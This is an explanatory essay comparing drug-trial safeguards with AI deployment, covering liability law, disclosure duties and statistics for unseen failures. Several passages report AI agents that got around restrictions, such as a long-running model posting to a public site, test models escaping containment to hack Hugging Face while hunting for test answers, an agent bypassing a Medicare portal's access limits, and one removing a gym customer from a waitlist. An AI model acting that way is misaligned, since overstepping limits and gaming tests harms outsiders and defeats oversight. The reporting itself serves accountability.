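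The companies more clearly failed to look for the risk of moving to 50 milligrams, because they could have waited for the missing blood results. Those results might not have predicted brain damage, but they could have shown whether the drug was building up faster than expected. D'Autume and Duhamel thought both companies were not cautious enough in choosing the dose, although no rule forbade it.

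Bird and colleagues, who had all served on the working party that examined the London trial, were more critical of the BIA 10-2474 protocol. It set no doses for the repeated-dose groups. It required the companies to stop raising the dose if four people in a group had severe drug-related effects of the same kind, or if six had significant drug-related changes in measures such as laboratory results. Only six people in each group took the drug, so the second rule could apply only if all six had such changes.

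They also criticised the official investigators for not comparing in detail what the protocol required with what the companies did. Eleven months after the man's death, Bial had still not published its investigator's brochure, although a copy had leaked. The French experts had not released the blood results from the higher doses either, so researchers planning to test a similar drug could not check how fast this one had built up.

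## What a developer should have known: foreseeability and the duty to test

A company that never tested its agent on photographs would know nothing about how the agent handles them, so it could tell Ines nothing about this and still satisfy any rule that requires only honesty. Statisticians raised this problem about drug trials after TGN1412 put six men in intensive care. By then, American courts had been arguing about it for 25 years in cases about asbestos and antibiotics.

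### Three standards for a sponsor

The Royal Statistical Society proposed three standards for the companies and researchers who run first-in-human trials. Utmost good faith, an idea from insurance law, requires them to tell volunteers everything relevant, including how the trial works. They may hide only who receives the drug and who the placebo. Adequate communication requires them to make sure volunteers understand the risks, preferably through numbers and concrete comparisons. The Society praises this example: of 1,000 twenty-year-old smokers who do not give up, about one will be murdered, six will die in motor accidents, and 250 will die of smoking before they are 65.

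A sponsor could meet both standards and still tell volunteers almost nothing, because it had made little effort to learn about the drug. The Society therefore also asks for competent risk assessment. The sponsor must take due care in its experiments and calculations to estimate how large the risk is and how reliable that estimate is.

In its example, two researchers, Smith and Jones, both put the chance of a side effect in the first volunteer at about 0.9 per cent. Jones is certain of that figure. Smith is 99 per cent sure that the drug harms only one person in 1,000, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it harms 80 per cent of people who take it. Smith's overall estimate is therefore 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.009.

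If the first volunteer falls ill, Jones still gives the second a 0.9 per cent chance of harm. Smith now thinks it 89 per cent likely that the drug is the dangerous kind (0.008 ÷ 0.009), and gives the second volunteer a 71 per cent chance of harm. Smith has second-order uncertainty (uncertainty about how large a probability is), which further research might reduce. The Society thinks Smith has a moral obligation to do that research first if it can be done without human subjects. Both researchers could truthfully print "0.9 per cent" on a consent form, so volunteers could not tell from the number that Smith still had research to do.

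The Society accepts that nobody can remove all the uncertainty before a trial, since the trial's purpose is to reduce it. It does not settle how much care is required, and a sponsor has some reason to prefer a low standard.

### How a duty to disclose can reward ignorance

The incentive problem runs as follows:

1. A developer has to disclose, and pay for, only the risks it knows about.
2. Testing costs money and may turn an unknown risk into a known one.
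3. A developer that does not test saves the money and never acquires the duty.
4. Therefore, as far as these duties go, a developer does better by not testing.

Suppose a test costs £50,000 and has a one in ten chance of revealing a fault. The fault would cost the developer £100,000 to fix, or cost users £2 million if left in the product. If the developer is liable only for known faults, skipping the test costs it nothing, while testing costs an average of £50,000 + 0.1 × £100,000 = £60,000. If it is also liable for faults that the test would have found, skipping the test costs an average of 0.1 × £2 million = £200,000, so testing is cheaper. But this depends on users tracing their losses to the fault and winning in court. If they recover only a quarter of their losses, skipping the test costs an average of £50,000, which is again less than the cost of testing.

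Developers also test for other reasons, mainly because customers abandon products that don't work. This pressure protects people best against failures they notice quickly and can blame on the product. Horvath, a legal scholar who studies medical devices, argues that information about risk is expensive to produce and that lawsuits by injured patients can push manufacturers to produce and disclose it. But he finds that American courts are making lawsuits less likely to have this effect, even though he puts the toll of medical devices over one recent ten-year period at up to 83,000 people killed and 1.7 million injured.

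Lawmakers can remove developers' incentive to stay ignorant of risks by making them liable for risks they should have known about, or by requiring tests whether or not anyone is hurt. Liability lets the developer, who knows the product best, choose the tests, but it depends on victims who can sue. A legal duty to test can work before anyone is harmed, but someone has to decide what the tests should cover and may leave something out. OpenAI's required tests for the GPT-4o update, for example, did not include sycophancy.

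### Why developers of AI agents overlook risks

The incentive argument describes a developer that calculates, but Lee, He and colleagues (2026) heard more ordinary explanations in *The Perils of Agency*. They interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of AI agents, each from a different product team. Nine said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established guidance, expertise or clear responsibilities. One described having "zero resources available". Ten struggled to assess risks at all. A developer of a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct, and another developer could not get enough realistic examples from the client.

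The developers were most alert to risks that threatened the product. Nineteen talked about inaccuracy and 16 about actions that nobody could explain or trace. Job losses and the privacy of end users received less attention, although 14 worried about agents leaking confidential or personal information, mainly company or customer data. Fifteen described limited responsibility for parts that others had built, or for matters they regarded as somebody else's job. Even when developers knew about a risk, 22 mentioned the engineering cost of dealing with it and nine mentioned time pressure. One developer called their team's reliance on a disclaimer "just giving up".

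The interviews offer some support for legal duties. Eleven developers gave priority to risks that could bring financial or legal penalties, and laws such as the EU's AI Act helped to get those risks considered. The developers also gave more priority to some risks they did not yet know how to control, which is the opposite of wilful ignorance. But they all worked for one company, and Lee and colleagues chose people with experience of tackling these risks, who were probably more alert to them than most. Few people would also admit to an interviewer that they had avoided a test for fear of the result.

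Knowledge can also fail to reach the person who needs it. In *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024), a cyber-security expert recalls a car's braking system with around 20 sensors, all using machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign it off told him the vehicle had no machine learning. This is one man's account, but it shows why it can be hard to say what "the developer" knew. A rule based on what the developer should have known removes the need to identify an employee who actually knew.

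### What American courts decided about unknowable dangers

In American law, a product can be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Manufacturers may answer with the state-of-the-art defence, arguing that nobody could have discovered the danger when they sold the product.

The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers and bereaved families had sued makers and distributors of asbestos products over exposure going back to the 1930s. The companies claimed that until the 1960s doctors thought asbestos endangered only workers in textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. Other evidence suggested that the industry knew far earlier, but the judges denied the defence even assuming the companies were right.

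The judges reasoned that strict liability concerns whether the product was safe, not whether the maker was to blame. They thought the people who profit from a product or use it should share the cost of injuries through its price, rather than leaving it to the victims. The companies objected that liability cannot help anyone avoid a danger that nobody can discover. The judges replied that what science can discover at a given time depends partly on how much the industry has spent on safety research, so making companies pay for undiscovered hazards would encourage them to spend more. They also worried about trials in which experts would speculate about what somebody could have known in 1940 if companies had spent the proper amount.

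The companies' objection still has some force, because no developer can avoid a particular harm that no research would have revealed. For these unforeseeable risks, the rule works mainly as insurance. It affects research through the doubtful cases, where a company can no longer escape liability by arguing that its ignorance was unavoidable.

Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court confined *Beshada* to its own facts in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because her father, a doctor, gave her a tetracycline antibiotic when she was small. He said it was Lederle's Declomycin, which then carried no warning about teeth. The court held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew of or should have known of from information it could reasonably obtain. It wrote that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". King makes much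 the same complaint about the standard clause in consent forms, but thinks researchers can still usefully explain why they are uncertain.

Under the *Feldman* rule, manufacturers must know what an expert in the field would know, and they may have to run tests and seek out information about how people use their products. If enough doctors or customers complain, the manufacturer may have to issue a warning before anyone has proved the cause. The manufacturer has to prove that it could not have obtained the information, because it is the expert and often does its own testing. Placing the burden of proof on the manufacturer would help someone like Ines, who has no access to the company's test records.

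Lederle was eventually held liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about. The liability covered the 13 months between November 1962, when it asked the FDA to approve new labels, and December 1963, when it changed them (New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division, 1992). For part of that time, the FDA had accepted a warning on other tetracyclines but said there was practically no clinical evidence about Declomycin. Still, the Supreme Court doubted that the rules had stopped Lederle from warning doctors. AI developers face a similar choice when they find a fault in one model and have not yet confirmed it in a closely related one.

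In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), a federal judge held that *Beshada* still applied to asbestos, so manufacturers could not argue under New Jersey law that the danger had been unknowable. By contrast, the California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) allowed that defence in a suit by an electrician who had worked at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976. The majority reasoned that without it, a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. In an earlier drug case, the same court had feared that companies would develop fewer new products if later discoveries could make them liable. Justice Broussard agreed with the result in *Anderson* but stressed that it was narrow and concerned claims about missing warnings. The court later let patients sue drug makers on the same terms,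 over side effects that were known or that science could reasonably have revealed.

The Third Restatement of product liability law, a scholarly summary that the American Law Institute published in 1998, also limits the duty to warn to foreseeable risks. Courts often follow such summaries but do not have to. The Restatement's commentary makes sellers responsible for reasonable testing before sale and treats them as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed, so a seller cannot avoid the duty to warn by skipping the tests.

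The duty to test matters more for AI than it did for asbestos. Any scientist with access to exposed workers could study asbestos dust, so a court could ask what the medical literature contained. Before release, usually only the developer and the testers it invites can run a new model, and the literature may contain nothing about its faults. What the developer could have known therefore depends almost entirely on which tests it should have run. The judges in *Beshada* were right that juries would find such questions difficult. A jury might have to decide, for example, whether a careful developer in 2025 would have tried a second harness.

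### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's revised product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her loss, but she does not have to prove carelessness.

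A manufacturer can still escape liability with the development-risk defence, by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. The relevant period continues after launch for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for instance by supplying updates. In the case of the new camera format, the developer could perhaps rely on the defence for the first ruined photographs, but hardly for those ruined after complaints had revealed the fault.

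Ines would probably recover nothing for her lost pictures, because the directive covers destroyed data only if the owner does not use it professionally. A father who lost his holiday photographs could claim. Courts can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective. A company that never ran tests has no results to hand over, but it would struggle to prove that nobody could have found the fault.

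The same unforeseeable fault could make a developer liable in one member state and not in another. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the development-risk defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product when the public interest justifies this. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law.

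### Laws that require developers to look

The EU's AI Act requires some testing before anyone is hurt. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them using current methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. It lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. They must elicit the model's capabilities well enough to avoid underestimating them. These requirements come closer than most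 to a duty to search for failures that nobody has listed. However, signatories send the full results to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks.

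SB 53 enforces something like utmost good faith. It does much less to require competent risk assessment, since it sets no minimum list of tests and a developer that writes a modest framework only has to follow that framework. Because the frameworks are published, outsiders can at least compare them and ask why one company skipped a test that its rivals ran. Neither SB 53 nor the European code would have required a warning that an agent might give out Matt Robb's address or throw away Ines's photographs. For ordinary harms like these, people depend largely on consumer law and liability.

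### Failure-to-warn claims against chatbot companies

Families have begun to test how American liability law applies to chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her claims included defective design and failure to warn. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court ruled in these cases on what the companies should have known.

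In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They claim that the company failed to warn users about known dangers of ChatGPT and cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o to release it sooner. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that it had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in California that month.

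On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long conversations. Under the rule in *Anderson*, the company's liability depends largely on when it learned this or could have learned it. If it knew while Adam was using ChatGPT, it failed to disclose a known risk. If it had not looked for the weakness, it could still be liable for failing to warn, provided a reasonable programme of long test conversations would have shown it. OpenAI's test records are likely to be the best evidence of what it knew and what it could have learned.

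## How releasing an AI system differs from running a first trial

Researchers try a new drug on a small group of people before anyone can sell it. An AI developer also tests a new model, but mostly by setting it tasks, and the first large group of people to use it may be the general public. The table compares eight safeguards of a first-in-human trial with their nearest equivalents for AI systems of 2025 or 2026. Several examples come from the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI later described in some detail.

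| Safeguard | First-in-human trial | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review beforehand | An ethics board must approve the trial | None for the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI itself decided to release despite some testers' unease |
| Number of people exposed at once | Typically about eight in the first group | No comparable limit: ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the update |
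| Staggered exposure | Groups take rising doses in turn | Partial: OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users before the rest |
| Individual monitoring | Staff examine each volunteer and test their blood | Partial: in 2026 OpenAI built a monitor for an internal agent, but it checks the agent's actions and not the user's welfare |
| Stopping rules | The protocol sets out in advance what halts dosing | Partial: OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after its release started, once it saw the problem |
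| Right to withdraw | A volunteer can leave at any time | Yes for ChatGPT's subscribers, who can cancel, but not for other people whom an agent affects |
| Compensation for injury | The Helsinki Declaration requires it | Mainly through lawsuits, such as the Raine family's case against OpenAI |
| A defined end | The protocol fixes how long each person takes part | None for OpenAI's dots, which are "always-on" |

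Real trials can fall short of what the middle column describes. In a London trial, staff dosed six men ten minutes apart, too quickly to see the first fall ill before dosing the others. AI developers have one advantage over drug companies because they can often reverse a release, while a dose can't be removed from a volunteer. OpenAI returned all users to the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day.

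The biggest difference is in independent review. An ethics board can forbid a trial, but outside experts who test an AI model usually cannot block its release. They may also be brought in late. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period would exclude any warning signs from earlier weeks. OpenAI admits in its own report that it missed several such signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

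Stopping rules also differ in scale. In Rennes, the companies suspended dosing after one man became gravely ill. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, concentrates on "severe harm", which the April 2025 version defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says its safeguards also cover lesser harms, but a user who has lost her files cannot tell from the definition of severe harm how many such losses would make OpenAI stop.

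Compensation for injury is not always required in medical research either. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) compared the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration (the World Medical Association's code for research on people) and the US Common Rule's criteria for approving research. He found that only the Helsinki Declaration requires compensation for injured volunteers.

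### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI once held back a language model, GPT-2, because it feared malicious uses, but later decided that this caution had been out of proportion to the model's power. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI explains that it used to expect powerful AI to arrive in a single jump, which developers could only practise for. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the approach as treating safety as a science.

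The best evidence for this policy comes from a model that the public had not used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring, and once told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It got around its restrictions and posted them on a public website, because the task's instructions were to post there. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, and OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour.

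OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has checked it. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. However, OpenAI assessed the safeguards itself, and the replays did not reproduce the model's behaviour exactly.

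The episode is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing a model to the public, since use by a limited group of staff was enough to reveal these failures. Even this limited use affected outsiders. By the time OpenAI took the post down, other people working on the same public challenge had seen the model's method and copied it. They probably welcomed the method, but if the post had contained somebody's private data, they could have copied that just as easily.

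The rarer a failure is, the more users a developer needs to detect it. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 each week. Among 100,000 users, it would harm about ten in the first week, which may be enough for somebody to notice. Among 500 million, it would harm 50,000. But a fault that harms one user in ten million would probably not appear in the smaller group. OpenAI is therefore right that some failures come to light only in wide use. This is a reason to add users in steps, leaving time between steps for complaints to arrive.

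### An experiment on people who did not enrol

Critics object that the people who reveal these failures never agreed to look for them. In 2007, an expert group advising the European Commission said society was in an "unavoidably experimental state" that the public seldom hears about. In a passage van de Poel quotes, the group saw serious ethical issues if citizens are "routinely being enrolled without negotiation as experimental subjects".

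The objection is weaker for ChatGPT agent, because subscribers could read Altman's description of it as experimental before they tried it. It is stronger for the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI did not announce in advance. Someone who opened ChatGPT that weekend to talk about leaving her husband saw the same app as the week before and had no reason to think she was trying something new.

Calling a release an experiment also suggests that somebody can cancel it, or that people can withdraw if the results are unacceptable, as *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* points out about the word in a paper on biofuels. But a user who stops using her own AI agent can't fully withdraw, because other people's agents still affect her.

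OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to learn by deploying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, draws the opposite conclusion in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. It argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it without killing everyone. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. This argument is strong for superintelligence but has little bearing on an agent that misfiles photographs. OpenAI could answer that developers learn to control more powerful systems from failures like misfiled photographs. That is true only if later systems fail in much the same ways as earlier ones, and the long-running model had already failed in ways that its predecessors had not.

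### Harm to people who never used the system

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack computer systems. It had relaxed their safeguards for the test and put them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for the answers to the test.

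Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal data and several of the company's login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and data it hosts for the public, but advised its users to replace their access tokens. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the models had used four accounts on four other services, and that the outsiders whose property they accessed included a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

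A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. When the portal denied it access to some information, it bypassed the restriction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and the Australian government called the impact "relatively minor".

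The delay in reporting the intrusion angered the government more. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites documents, released by the Australian government at a senator's request, that date the intrusion to 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, at an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody read the message until the next day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time since August checking the facts. The government had not noticed the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

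No warning to OpenAI's users could have covered these harms, because they came from tests inside OpenAI. Some people at Hugging Face or in the Australian government may well use ChatGPT, but their use of it did not cause the harm. The research prototype had no customers or terms of service, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so nobody outside the company could have accepted or refused the risk. OpenAI owed these people secure containment beforehand and prompt notice afterwards.

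Ordinary use can also harm people other than the user. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* identifies the business as a gym and quotes a lawyer who thinks the user, the maker of the agent software or the developer of the model might be liable. The Directorate advises people to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but most people would probably have thought a gym booking qualified. A better warning might have made this user more careful, but the customer who lost the place would not have seen it.

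Gene-transfer research has dealt with risks to bystanders for decades. The virus may spread to the patient's family and the staff who treat her, and the treatment may affect children she has later. King describes precautions that include contraception for both men and women and a request to follow any pregnancy that begins during the study. These bystanders don't sign the consent form either, but researchers can usually say who they are likely to be, and the patient can help to protect them. Ethics boards also review these trials first, and King regards that review, rather than the consent form, as the main protection. An agent with internet access can affect anyone whose systems it can reach, so neither its user nor its developer could list the people likely to be affected. No board considers the risks to those people, such as the next person on the gym's waiting list.

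### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel's framework is for technologies whose risks people cannot yet judge from experience. Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, was experimental in his sense, but a bridge of a familiar design is not. He begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change.

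The textbook writers Martin and Schinzinger proposed informed consent as the test for such technologies. If nobody could identify everyone affected, a group with similar interests would consent for them. Van de Poel finds it unclear whether this group must be unanimous. If so, each member has the veto that Hansson objected to. He doubts that a majority decision would still be consent. When the hazards are unknown, the information a rational person would need to decide may not exist.

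Van de Poel therefore returned to the principles behind consent and the other rules of medical research. He sorted the requirements of the three research codes under four principles (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice) and added responsibility as a fifth heading. He then rewrote the requirements as sixteen conditions for technology, changing those that assumed knowledge nobody has. For example, the medical codes require the benefits to justify the risks. Nobody can weigh benefits against unknown harms, so he asks only whether it is reasonable to expect some benefit to society.

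Eight of the conditions bear most directly on unknown hazards, and a developer can meet all of them without knowing what the hazard is. Those who introduce a technology should first learn what they can by other reasonable means, such as laboratory tests. They should monitor what happens, be able and willing to stop, contain the risks, and scale up deliberately. They should avoid locking people into the technology or weakening society's ability to cope with surprises. Any harm should be reversible, or they should compensate for it.

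Recent AI systems have met some of these conditions but not others. OpenAI showed it was willing to stop when it withdrew the GPT-4o update and paused the long-running model. It did less well at learning about risks beforehand, because it had not tested the update for sycophancy. It tried the update on a small group but released it to everyone within two days. Its monitoring missed the Medicare intrusion for weeks, and its containment failed in the Hugging Face tests.

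Hugging Face's response shows why resilience matters. Its investigators first asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The company then used a model with public weights on its own computers. If it had relied only on the commercial models, the analysis would have taken much longer.

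Other conditions require that the people exposed be informed, have a say in how the experiment runs, and be able to withdraw. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* has applied van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where withdrawal is difficult. An employee whose firm has rebuilt its procedures around an agent can't simply opt out. Van de Poel also wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment. Legislators in the European Union and California have passed rules for advanced AI, but they did not vote on the GPT-4o update. Van de Poel does not specify whether approving the rules would be enough.

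Van de Poel describes his conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. This makes them flexible but easy to dispute. OpenAI could cite its monitoring and its pauses, Hugging Face could cite the failed containment, and the framework has no weights for deciding between these arguments.

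## Estimating how much is still unknown

Van de Poel wants developers to learn what they can before release and then scale up deliberately. To do either well, a developer needs a rough idea of how much it has yet to find. Statisticians can sometimes put an upper bound on how common unseen failures are, or estimate how soon a new kind will turn up, without knowing what those failures are.

### What a clean set of tests proves

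Suppose an agent completes *n* test jobs without a failure. If it fails each job independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

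After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate that would produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean tests. With small numbers the bound is very loose. If the first six volunteers take a new drug and all stay well, the equation still allows a harm rate of 39 per cent. (The shortcut 3/*n* is too rough here and gives 50.)

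A 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate means that, if the true rate were above the bound, a test run with no recorded failures would happen less than one time in twenty. How likely the true rate is to be below the bound also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing. Testers can miss failures, too. If a system loses half the photographs in a folder while tidying it, a tester who checks only that the folder looks tidy will record a success.

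A rate can also look low because it includes many low-risk cases. The Royal Statistical Society imagines a rule that no volunteer may face a risk above 1 in 10,000, and a drug whose risk is 1 in 5,000. If the researchers recruit one extra volunteer on a placebo for each one on the drug, every volunteer's risk falls to 1 in 10,000, though the drug is no safer. An AI developer could lower its reported rate in the same way by counting millions of requests for recipes alongside a few thousand jobs involving a bank account. The Society suggests judging a trial by the number of serious side effects it is likely to cause, which adding volunteers on a placebo does not change.

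### When everybody uses the same model

The expected number of injuries can still hide an important difference. Smith and Jones, the Society's two researchers, both put the first volunteer's risk at about 0.009, but Smith's figure averages a very likely 0.001 with an unlikely 0.8. They therefore disagree about the chance that the first two volunteers both come to harm:

- Jones: 0.009² ≈ 0.00008
- Smith: 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.8² ≈ 0.0064

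Smith's figure is about 80 times as high, because in his view one fact about the drug decides what happens to both people.

With 1,000 people, both researchers expect about nine injuries on average. Jones thinks the number will be close to nine and would be astonished by 30. Smith thinks there will almost certainly be about one, but sees a 1 per cent chance of about 800. A developer or regulator can't ignore this difference, though a person deciding only for herself can, since her own risk is the same either way.

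Software used by everyone is more like Smith's drug. If 1,000 shopkeepers each hire a different bookkeeper, one bookkeeper's misunderstanding of tax spoils one set of accounts, but if they all use the same model, the same mistake may appear in all 1,000 sets in the same week. The 0.9 per cent risk might be acceptable with separate bookkeepers, because the other bookkeepers' fees could compensate the customers affected, but a fund that can pay nine customers may not be able to pay 800.

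Smith also has more to gain than Jones from a gradual release. If he gives the drug to three people and none of them is harmed, his estimate of the chance that it harms 80 per cent of people drops from 1 per cent to about 0.008 per cent, because such a drug would rarely leave three people in a row unharmed. Jones would learn nothing from those three people. A small trial can therefore rule out a failure that is common and quick to appear, but not one that is rare or slow to appear.

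### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

The rule of three applies to an agent that has not failed. Most agents have, and their developers can use the record of failures to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. Suppose a developer has logged 200 failures, and 12 kinds of failure appear in the log only once. If one of the 200 is picked at random, the chance that its kind does not appear among the other 199 is 12 in 200, or 6 per cent. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about the same.

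This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next one is new ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number seen

If the agent fails in one job out of 500 and does a million jobs a day, it will fail about 2,000 times a day, and about 120 of those failures will be of kinds not in the log. These could range from a misplaced comma to an emptied account, and the estimate does not show what they are or how bad they will be.

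In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied the method to software testing, borrowing it from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. He ran AFL, a tool that feeds a program altered inputs, on software that many browsers use to read images, and counted each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 8 in ten million. No input had crashed the program, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures were also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

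Estimating how many kinds remain is harder. Böhme used a formula that also includes the number of paths seen exactly twice. From his figures, the estimated total is about 6,400 paths after 12 hours but only about 5,200 after 24. AFL had already found 5,392 by the end of the week, so a developer who announced after one day that it had found 98 per cent of the paths would have been slightly too optimistic.

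The estimate can also be unstable when the sample is small. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, use the example of a language model asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The model named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three of the 15 answers appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer was 20 per cent. That is close to the true figure of 21 per cent, which they had to assume. One more or one fewer such answer would have moved the estimate to 27 or 13 per cent. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent when it depends heavily on things seen only once. In their simulations, the correction performed about as well as the ordinary estimate overall and did better mainly in small, scattered samples.

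*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a limit on the estimate's error that holds whatever the mix of common and rare kinds of failure. With 95 per cent confidence, the error is at most 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ *N*), where *N* is the number of observations. For the 200 logged failures, that comes to 36 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 42 per cent when the estimate is 6 per cent. For 10,000 failures, the limit is about five points. These limits cover the worst case and the usual error is probably much smaller, but a developer with 200 failures should not quote the 6 per cent as if it were a measurement.

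The estimate also depends on what someone decides to count as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies a related measure to wristbands and other wearable sensors that recognise what the wearer is doing. The measure is the share of a system's use that falls into situations with fewer than five examples in its data. In a public set of 1,533 short recordings from two people, sorting by activity gave 14 situations. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. With still finer divisions of the same recordings, about 95 per cent of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples.

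The percentage of failures that count as new depends on how broadly the developer defines its categories. If Ines's developer files every lost photograph under "deleted a file by mistake", the agent that discards half of each split picture has not produced a new kind of failure, whereas filing by camera and cause would make nearly every failure the first of its kind. Both are honest ways to keep a log, so the percentage means little to anyone who has not seen the categories, and a company could get a reassuring figure just by making them broad.

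### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

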